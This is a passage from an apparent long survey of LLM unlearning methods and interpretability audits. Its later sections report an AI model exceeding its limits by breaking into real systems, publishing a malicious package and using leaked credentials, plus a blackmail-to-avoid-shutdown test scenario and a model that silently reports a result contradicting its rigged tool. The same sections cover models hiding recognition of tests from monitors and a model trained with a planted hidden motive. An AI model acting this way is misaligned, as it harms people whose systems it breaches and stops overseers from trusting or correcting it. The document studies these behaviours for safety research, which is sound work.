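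Three methods from 2026 instead give the model something coherent to write. GUARD has another model rewrite the model's own responses that leak the knowledge, so that the reasoning gradually becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal. It then trains a short sequence of guidance vectors that make the model respond this way while its weights stay unchanged, and finally trains the weights to do the same without the vectors. Yan and colleagues compared GUARD with other methods after removing 1% of the invented authors from an 8-billion-weight model. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

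| Method | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Gradient difference | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Refusal training | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| R²MU | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| GUARD | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The team's own quality score penalises broken or invented responses to forget-set questions. GUARD keeps nearly all the model's utility and produces well-written responses, but it forgets less than R²MU, especially in the reasoning. A developer who cares most about leaks might not prefer it.

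CiPO has the model make up a different answer and reasoning that leads to it. Each round of training teaches the model to prefer this invented response to the one it currently gives. Li and colleagues argue that refusals are risky because a consistent "I don't know" can reveal which data a developer removed. They tested CiPO on 260 questions about real public figures, half of which the model had to forget. Accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on those questions and rose slightly, from 79% to 81%, on the rest. R²MU reduced accuracy to 35% on the questions to be forgotten, but also to 70% on the others. A drawback of CiPO is that the model now states falsehoods about real people, which is a problem when the data was removed to protect their privacy.

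Scores from different studies are hard to compare. For forgetting in answers, R²MU scored 1.00 in Maccoby and Wang's tests, 0.96 in Yan's and 0.49 in Li's, all after removing 1% of the authors from the same type of model. The teams used different training settings and some different measures. Li's team found that the model released with the benchmark was already badly damaged before any unlearning, scoring zero on school maths problems, so they trained their own. Yet every older method they tested on those problems, except R²MU, also scored zero. In Yan's tests, gradient ascent, gradient difference and refusal training lowered the model's score on a harder maths benchmark from 55% to between 41 and 47%, so poorly chosen training settings may explain some of Li's zeros.

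Leaks are also hard to measure. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that measurements of what removed knowledge remains in the reasoning can be confounded. Testing a model with direct questions may miss leaks, since *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that removed facts can come out through a different chain of reasoning.

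### Filtering the reasoning as the model writes it

REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's method, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier reads the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals something from the forget set, the software cuts the text, inserts a trained vector that steers the model toward a refusal, and has the model continue from there.

On the invented authors, no final answer leaked and every response was a coherent refusal. Utility stayed within 0.016 of the original. Responses took 5.9% longer on forget-set questions, where the software had to regenerate the text, and 0.8% longer on others. When the team asked new questions that combined several forgotten facts, the answers still didn't leak, but a few responses were not clean refusals.

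These are the best figures of any method here, but REDaCT meets neither definition of unlearning as a change to the model. Maccoby and Wang describe it as mitigation rather than deletion. The model still writes the facts it was meant to forget before the software cuts them, so the service must hold back the reasoning until the classifier has checked it. The developer also has to train that classifier on the data someone asked to have erased. This may be enough for a company that runs its own model and wants to stop it from discussing a topic, but like a steering vector, it offers no protection once the weights are public.

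## Checking whether knowledge is gone, and making removal last

Unlearning can erase knowledge from a model's weights, so the model would have to learn it again to regain it, or only suppress it, leaving it in the weights but unused in the model's answers. The difference matters once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

Developers rarely have a comparison model that was retrained without the forget set, so they run benchmarks and try to recover the knowledge. The recovery methods they can use depend on whether they have access to the model's text, activations or weights.

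### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Models learn about TOFU's invented authors only through fine-tuning, which takes little compute, so researchers can also fine-tune a model on data that leaves out the authors to be forgotten and compare it with the unlearned one. MUSE uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It measures whether a model still recites the text, answers questions about it or shows signs of having trained on it, and whether the model keeps its other abilities. It also measures how well a method works with larger forget sets and repeated requests. WMDP needs no fine-tuning because it covers hazardous knowledge that models already have from pretraining.

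| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What the benchmark misses |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Knowledge from pretraining, which may be harder to remove; varied wording, since many questions follow the same template |
| MUSE | Books and news articles | Questions that combine several facts |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | What the model writes in its own words; indirect questions |

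*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* points out that none of the three includes attempts to recover the knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same objection to WMDP and similar benchmarks, which use only direct, isolated questions.

### Asking in other ways

After unlearning, a model can fail a multiple-choice question because it no longer answers properly. Fan and colleagues show models that choose the wrong option after NPO or RMU but write nonsense when they have to answer in their own words. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that only 40% of one RMU model's answers were in the required format. About 40% of those were correct, compared with about 30% of all its answers, so part of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the format.

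Rewording a question can also bring answers back. In 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge about Harry Potter in several ways, including changing the format of the questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in English may not carry over to other languages.

Indirect questions test whether a model can still use a fact that it no longer states. For example, a model may have unlearned that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France but still know on which continent he held citizenship. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* uses six kinds of indirect question. Some follow a chain of facts, as in this example, while others use another name for the same person, rule out alternatives or reason backwards from something that is false. The score is

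forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before)

so a fall from 80% to 32% gives 0.6, or 60%.

One of the tested methods fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 59% on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on backward reasoning. Another method scored −43.9% on backward reasoning, meaning the model answered more of these questions correctly after unlearning than before. The hardest kind of question differed between methods. This metric only compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, so questions that the model could answer without the fact would also lower the score.

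### Asking again

In ordinary use, people ask follow-up questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) had models answer WMDP's biology questions twice. In one test, they asked the model to reconsider. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and removed that option before it tried again. In this second test, a model that guesses would get 25% right at first and a third of the remaining 75% on the second attempt, for a total of 50%.

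| Llama-3-8B model | First answer (%) | After reconsidering (%) | After removing a wrong first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 75.7 |
| Gradient difference | 25.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 70.2 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The models trained with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO had seemed to lose the knowledge, but asking them to reconsider recovered much of the lost accuracy. The request contained no information about the answer, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

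RMU looks much better here, but the model had also become unresponsive, so its answers reveal little about what it knows. When told that an answer was wrong but still allowed to choose it, the model picked a different one only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. Making the other methods stronger made the model similarly unresponsive.

Earlier conversation can also weaken unlearning. For Llama, a few turns on an unrelated subject raised accuracy on the unlearned topic. For Zephyr, another open model, the format of the earlier questions mattered more than their subject, and multiple-choice questions raised accuracy the most.

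### Reading the activations

Unlearning has not removed an answer if a probe can still read it from the model's activations. A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, especially after RMU, which trains the activations on forget texts to hold no useful information. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports that probes recovered nothing meaningful from RMU models in its tests, but other researchers have got such models to reveal the knowledge with carefully written prompts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) concludes that linear probes aren't powerful enough to detect information stored in the weights but absent from the activations.

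### Rounding the weights

Developers often save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. This can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose a weight was 0.52 in the original model and unlearning lowered it to 0.49. If the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1, both become 0.5 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can remove such changes. Because quantisation adds no information about the forget set, any knowledge that returns must have remained in the model after unlearning.

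In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, quantising Llama-3.1-8B restored 86% of the answers to direct questions that gradient ascent had removed, 82% of those that NPO had removed, and only 4% of those removed by a method that intervenes only on the first few tokens of an answer. However, Fan and colleagues found that quantising the weights to 4 bits hardly affected NPO and related methods on WMDP. They also found that the removal of hazardous knowledge generally withstood quantisation better than the removal of text from MUSE, so the kind of knowledge may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

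Quantisation can also make unlearning look better than it is. With RMU and refusal training, it lowered forget-set accuracy but lowered general ability more. A model can fail forget-set questions because it is damaged overall, without having lost the targeted knowledge specifically, so Fan's team recommends reporting both scores.

### Relearning tests and the recovery score

Anyone with the weights can also train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge comes back, which is called a relearning test. Suppose a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, 27% afterwards and 60% after brief retraining. Guessing would give 25%, so

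recovery = (after retraining − chance) / (before unlearning − chance) = (60 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 87.5%

A simpler score divides the retrained model's 60% accuracy by the original model's 65%, which gives 92%, but a model that has forgotten everything and guesses would still score 25/65, or 38%. The comparison is fairer if the original model gets the same retraining, because practice on such questions may improve it too. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 67%, the recovery score falls to 35/42, or 83%.

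The choice of training data matters more than the formula. Early tests retrained models on the forget set itself and measured how quickly the answers returned. But any model can learn facts it is shown, and nobody knew how quickly the answers had to return to rule out new learning.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing others. They chose facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of events in the 20th century. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, had Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. For all three unlearning methods, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This figure isn't corrected for guessing, and the correction would lower it. Even unlearning so strong that it ruined the model's other knowledge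 often failed to prevent recovery.

They also tested the method on a model they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of those birthdays brought accuracy on the other hidden ones back to 83%.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays in the ordinary way and then used gradient difference or training on wrong answers to remove them, the simpler score stayed below 35%, which could be little better than guessing. RMU's recovery rate was still high. TOFU also uses facts learned in fine-tuning, so it may make some methods look more durable than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

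Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that retraining on even loosely related text can restore unlearned knowledge. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter, they retrained it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". If the unlearning had been light, the model named Hermione Granger again in more than 70% of tests. They also retrained models on general public information related to WMDP. A judge model rated answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 5.9 for the original Zephyr model, 1.1 after unlearning with gradient difference and 5.2 after retraining.

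A simpler experiment suggests why this works. Hu's team trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, had it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test after 17 training steps if the original lists had seven repetitions of the pair. It did so in 23% of tests with three repetitions and never with one. Unlearning had made both names less probable but left the association between them in place.

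### When recovery is ordinary learning

Recovery is evidence of suppression only if the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information, which may reteach it what it had forgotten. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

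The best control is a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen their random birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining taught it little. Hu's experiment with public information is weaker evidence because the text, though it didn't contain the answers, was about the same subject and could have helped a model work some of them out.

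A model's score after retraining can sometimes reflect new learning. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on WMDP's biology questions, a model unlearned with NPO got 66.7% of the held-out questions right after retraining, compared with 64.0% for the original model. The extra points can't be recovered knowledge. The retraining may have taught the model something about such questions, or the difference may be noise.

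A relearning test that recovers nothing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Their test also requires independent facts, so it can't check whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### Similar wording matters more than topic

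In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when retraining brings back forgotten knowledge, similar wording matters more than a shared topic, contrary to what researchers had assumed. An earlier comparison had given the model more training steps on the related texts, and with equal training, most of the advantage of those texts disappeared. On Harry Potter, meaningless filler such as "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as descriptions of the characters. This is good evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than erased, because the filler contains no information about Harry Potter.

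They then separated topic from wording using TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test was whether it could again give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. To compare wording, the team counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

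similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

The questions about different authors scored 0.45 on average and those about the same authors 0.23.

The similarly worded set consistently brought back more names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while those questions restored none. This is surprising because the questions and their answers contained the names the model was supposed to forget.

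To explain this, Yoon's team measured how much unlearning suppressed each part of an answer. In one answer, unlearning suppressed the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", more than the name, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Retraining on other authors restores the opening, and the name can then follow, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

This suggests that rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning would be an easy improvement, because the method couldn't then rely on suppressing one template. When the team did this, no names came back after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so wording may matter less for facts that a model has read in many forms.

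### Changes that retraining easily reverses

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the feed-forward activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget texts. They used principal component analysis to separate the few high-variance directions, which many texts share, from the many minor components, along which the activations vary much less.

Unlearning mainly changed activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. Using a simplified linear model of training, the team derived

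recovery along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If c is 1 and T is 3, a direction with variance 1 recovers by 95%, while one with variance 0.01 recovers by only 3%.

Their method therefore removes the average activation and the highest-variance directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the low-variance directions. Ren's team blamed large changes in such directions for the collapse of models after many factual edits, but the models unlearned with this method kept nearly all their general ability.

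### Making unlearned models harder to retrain

Sharpness-aware training is an older attempt at durable unlearning. At each step, it looks for the small change to the weights that would do most to undo the forgetting, then trains the model to keep the forget loss low even after that change:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to them and ρ for the maximum size of that change. If brief retraining changes the weights only slightly, it should then recover less of the removed knowledge.

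Xiao and colleagues compared this with their own method, using Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's biology questions. CIR, which filters shared directions out of each update, appears both alone and combined with the minor-component method. The last column gives the recovery score described above, calculated with chance accuracy at 25% and the original model's accuracy at 64.0%.

| Method | MMLU (%) | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | Recovery (%) |
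|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 51.9 | 25.9 | 66.7 | 107 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 53.4 | 29.2 | 61.9 | 95 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 64 |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 51.9 | 27.2 | 49.0 | 62 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 87 |
| MLP Breaking, sharpness-aware | 57.5 | 21.8 | 48.5 | 60 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 12 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 4 |

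Sharpness-aware training helped MLP Breaking but did little for RMU. Most of the improvement in the last two rows came from CIR, and the rest came from the minor components. The minor components contributed more on the cybersecurity questions, where they lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, which is still above chance.

The team also tried a stronger attack, in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. On biology, accuracy rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. They did not test whether the method withstands quantisation or adversarial prompts.

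Fan and colleagues, some of whom had developed the sharpness-aware method, found that it improved durability more consistently. In their tests, NPO generally withstood retraining on forget-set data better than RMU, the opposite of the order in the table. But when they retrained the models on unrelated tasks such as school maths, RMU held up better on multiple-choice questions. A developer therefore needs to test both kinds of retraining, and a ranking from one study may not hold in another.

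Layered unlearning is meant to keep retraining on some removed facts from restoring all of them. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set (the facts to be removed), so disabling it for some facts also restores the rest. The layered method divides the forget set into groups A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining on C should then disable the last mechanism but leave the earlier ones that suppress A.

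With RMU on Zephyr, retraining on C brought accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 26% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning didn't help in the other direction, where retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 45% after ordinary unlearning and 50% after layered unlearning. It also protected A less when the retraining used ordinary text related to C instead of multiple-choice questions, with accuracy on A reaching 36%.

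### Building a model without the knowledge

Another approach is distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, in this case the unlearned model. If the teacher never outputs the forgotten knowledge, a student that starts with random weights has no suppressed copy of it to recover. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed a version that needs less compute, in which the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to repair the damage. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute.

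Developers can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from an existing model unless the developer trains it again from scratch.

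Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to limit the harm from hazardous documents that a filter misses. During pretraining, text labelled as hazardous updates only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. Unlabelled hazardous text can still update the other weights, but much of the knowledge from it tends to end up in the reserved weights too, because they already handle that topic.

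Igor Shilov and colleagues improved on this in 2025 with selective gradient masking, which sets the updates from labelled text to zero everywhere outside the reserved weights. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. Restoring this knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after RMU.

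| Remedy | Extra cost | Durability in tests | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware training | About twice the computation per unlearning step | Inconsistent | Retraining often restores most of the knowledge |
| Layered unlearning | Several unlearning runs, each with its own settings | Good for the groups unlearned first | Retraining on an early group can restore later ones |
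| Changing minor components | An analysis of activations before unlearning | High when combined with CIR | Untested against quantisation and adversarial prompts |
| Distillation | A large share of the cost of training a new model | Close to retraining on filtered data in small tests | The student can learn whatever the teacher still reveals |
| Filtering pretraining data | A new pretraining run if the model already exists | High, even after long retraining | Missed documents, and information supplied in the prompt |
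| Selective gradient masking | A new pretraining run, with labels and reserved weights chosen in advance | Much higher than RMU in small models | Unproven in large models, and no help with information in the prompt |

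## Using several methods on one unexplained behaviour

A developer who filters training data or unlearns a topic already knows what should go. When a model does something nobody can explain, the developer has to find the cause first, and this usually takes several methods. It makes sense to start with steps that need only text and to leave changes to the model until there is a specific explanation to test:

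1. Reproduce the behaviour and record how often it occurs.
2. Read the model's written reasoning for leads.
3. Vary the prompt, one detail at a time.
4. Read the activations for concepts that the text doesn't mention.
5. State a hypothesis that predicts something not yet observed.
6. Intervene on the activations to test it.
7. Search the training data for examples that could have taught the behaviour.
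8. Repair the data or the weights.
9. Retest on the original prompts and on new ones.

Investigators form a hypothesis before they search the training set, because the set is too large to search without knowing what to look for. In practice, they often go back a step or skip one.

### English prompts and Russian answers

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language when the prompt was entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian answer contained the word "vodka", but two findings suggest that the word was not the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in sentences but often invents details. The descriptions already mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka". The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka"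 with "champagne".

That test changed only one word in one prompt, so the team also looked at five conversations that had each switched to a different language. They counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never named other foreign languages. If the autoencoder had been naming foreign languages at random, the others should have appeared too.

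According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. This suggested that someone might have translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the original language and answer in it. The team searched the data and found such pairs.

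The malformed pairs are a convincing explanation, but Fraser-Taliente's team doesn't report removing them to see whether the switching stopped. The direct test would be to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the pairs and one without, and compare how often they switch. The team also doesn't report intervening on the representation of Russian. If replacing it with French produced a French answer, that would show that the representation determined the language of the reply. The replacement might not change the language, since Gurnee and colleagues made a similar swap and the model kept writing Spanish.

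In another case from the same audit, two kinds of internal evidence supported each other. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph was consistent with this, as features for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions did mention deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

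### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Developers usually check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, by searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show why this is unreliable. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

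Fraser-Taliente's team tried to measure awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 doesn't put in writing. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

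The absolute rates are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the description of any one of 50 tokens mentions a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it wrote about being tested more often than the autoencoder detected, apparently because the random sample rarely included those passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

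When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were within the noise. They also steered the model with a vector for being tested. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. This evidence is partly circular, because the autoencoder reads the activations that the vector changed. Three alignment tests in which the unsteered model had shown clear awareness provide better evidence, because subtracting the vector also reduced the remarks about testing in the model's own text.

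None of this shows whether a model behaves worse once its awareness of being tested is suppressed. Donnelly and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or removing remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model passed a test because it recognised that it was being tested.

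### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test, so these measurements could not be checked against a correct answer. In November 2026, Donnelly's team built a model that provides one. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any discussion of testing out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign in the final answer serves as the label for whether the model recognised the prompt as a test.

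When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it used the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions and in 14.8% of real user conversations. The rate on harmful requests from HarmBench was 5.0%, but rose to 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Stating that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset where the team tried it.

However, the sign mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question, rather than suspicion about the purpose of a request, which is probably more important in safety tests. In simulated agent tasks, the sign rarely appeared even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

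The team then tested whether probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The team built all three kinds of tool on the original Qwen model, so none could simply learn what the sign meant. The table shows results for the best version of each, applied just before the model began to reason. AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a response with the sign above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

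| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, on evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, on evaluation awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. The BBH scores mean little, since every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. However, training may have changed how the model represents tests, which would put tools built on the original model at a disadvantage. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a negative reading from any of the three tools as evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. The team did not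 test natural language autoencoders.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Researchers can also plant the cause of a behaviour, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide this.

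Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about these preferences as documented errors in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of audits. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

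The results changed when agents could search the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there. The autoencoder did help these agents, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. The sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

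The autoencoder also had advantages that an auditor might not have in practice. The part that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the invented study, and it may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation it was describing. Earlier work had shown the researchers which layer to read. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. Even at the better layer, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed.

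### Text monitors and activation probes compared

Once developers know which behaviour to look for, they need a monitor that can detect it in new responses. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared monitors that read text with probes that read activations. The models had 1 billion weights. Some wrote out their reasoning, and others used latent reasoning, which passes intermediate results forward as vectors.

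As in OpenAI's intervention evaluations, a monitor had to detect whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Here the hint was the correct answer. The text monitor was a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. For latent reasoning, it read words that the logit lens extracted from the vectors. The probe read the activations at the answer. Each pair of AUC scores in the table is for the dataset used for training, then a new one.

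| Type of reasoning | Monitor | Maths problems | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Text | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Probe | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Text | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Probe | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

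The text monitor worked well for maths because the written steps often contradicted the hinted answer. When the hint had changed the answer, that answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of the other cases. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for almost any option, so there were fewer contradictions to detect. When the researchers created contradictions by inserting reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

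The probe was usually the better monitor, and on familiar tasks it could make up for the loss of readable reasoning. But with SIM-CoT, it did little better than guessing on new everyday questions. Ferreira and colleagues had to train these small models to rely on hints, so the probe might perform differently on a large model that learned the behaviour in ordinary training.

### Investigating real incidents

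In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines these incidents and one found later. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

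Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic first concluded that the model had believed this, but later admitted that it should not have relied only on what the model wrote. To test this, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly done so for only 1%.

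The investigators also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the attack, the model acknowledged this possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original attack, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

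The model's activations suggested doubts that it had not written down. In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compared activations with the average activation before a given word, found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

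These readings don't establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. The second difference is small, and the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. It described some of the model's later answers to questions as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification, so this may only describe the text. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

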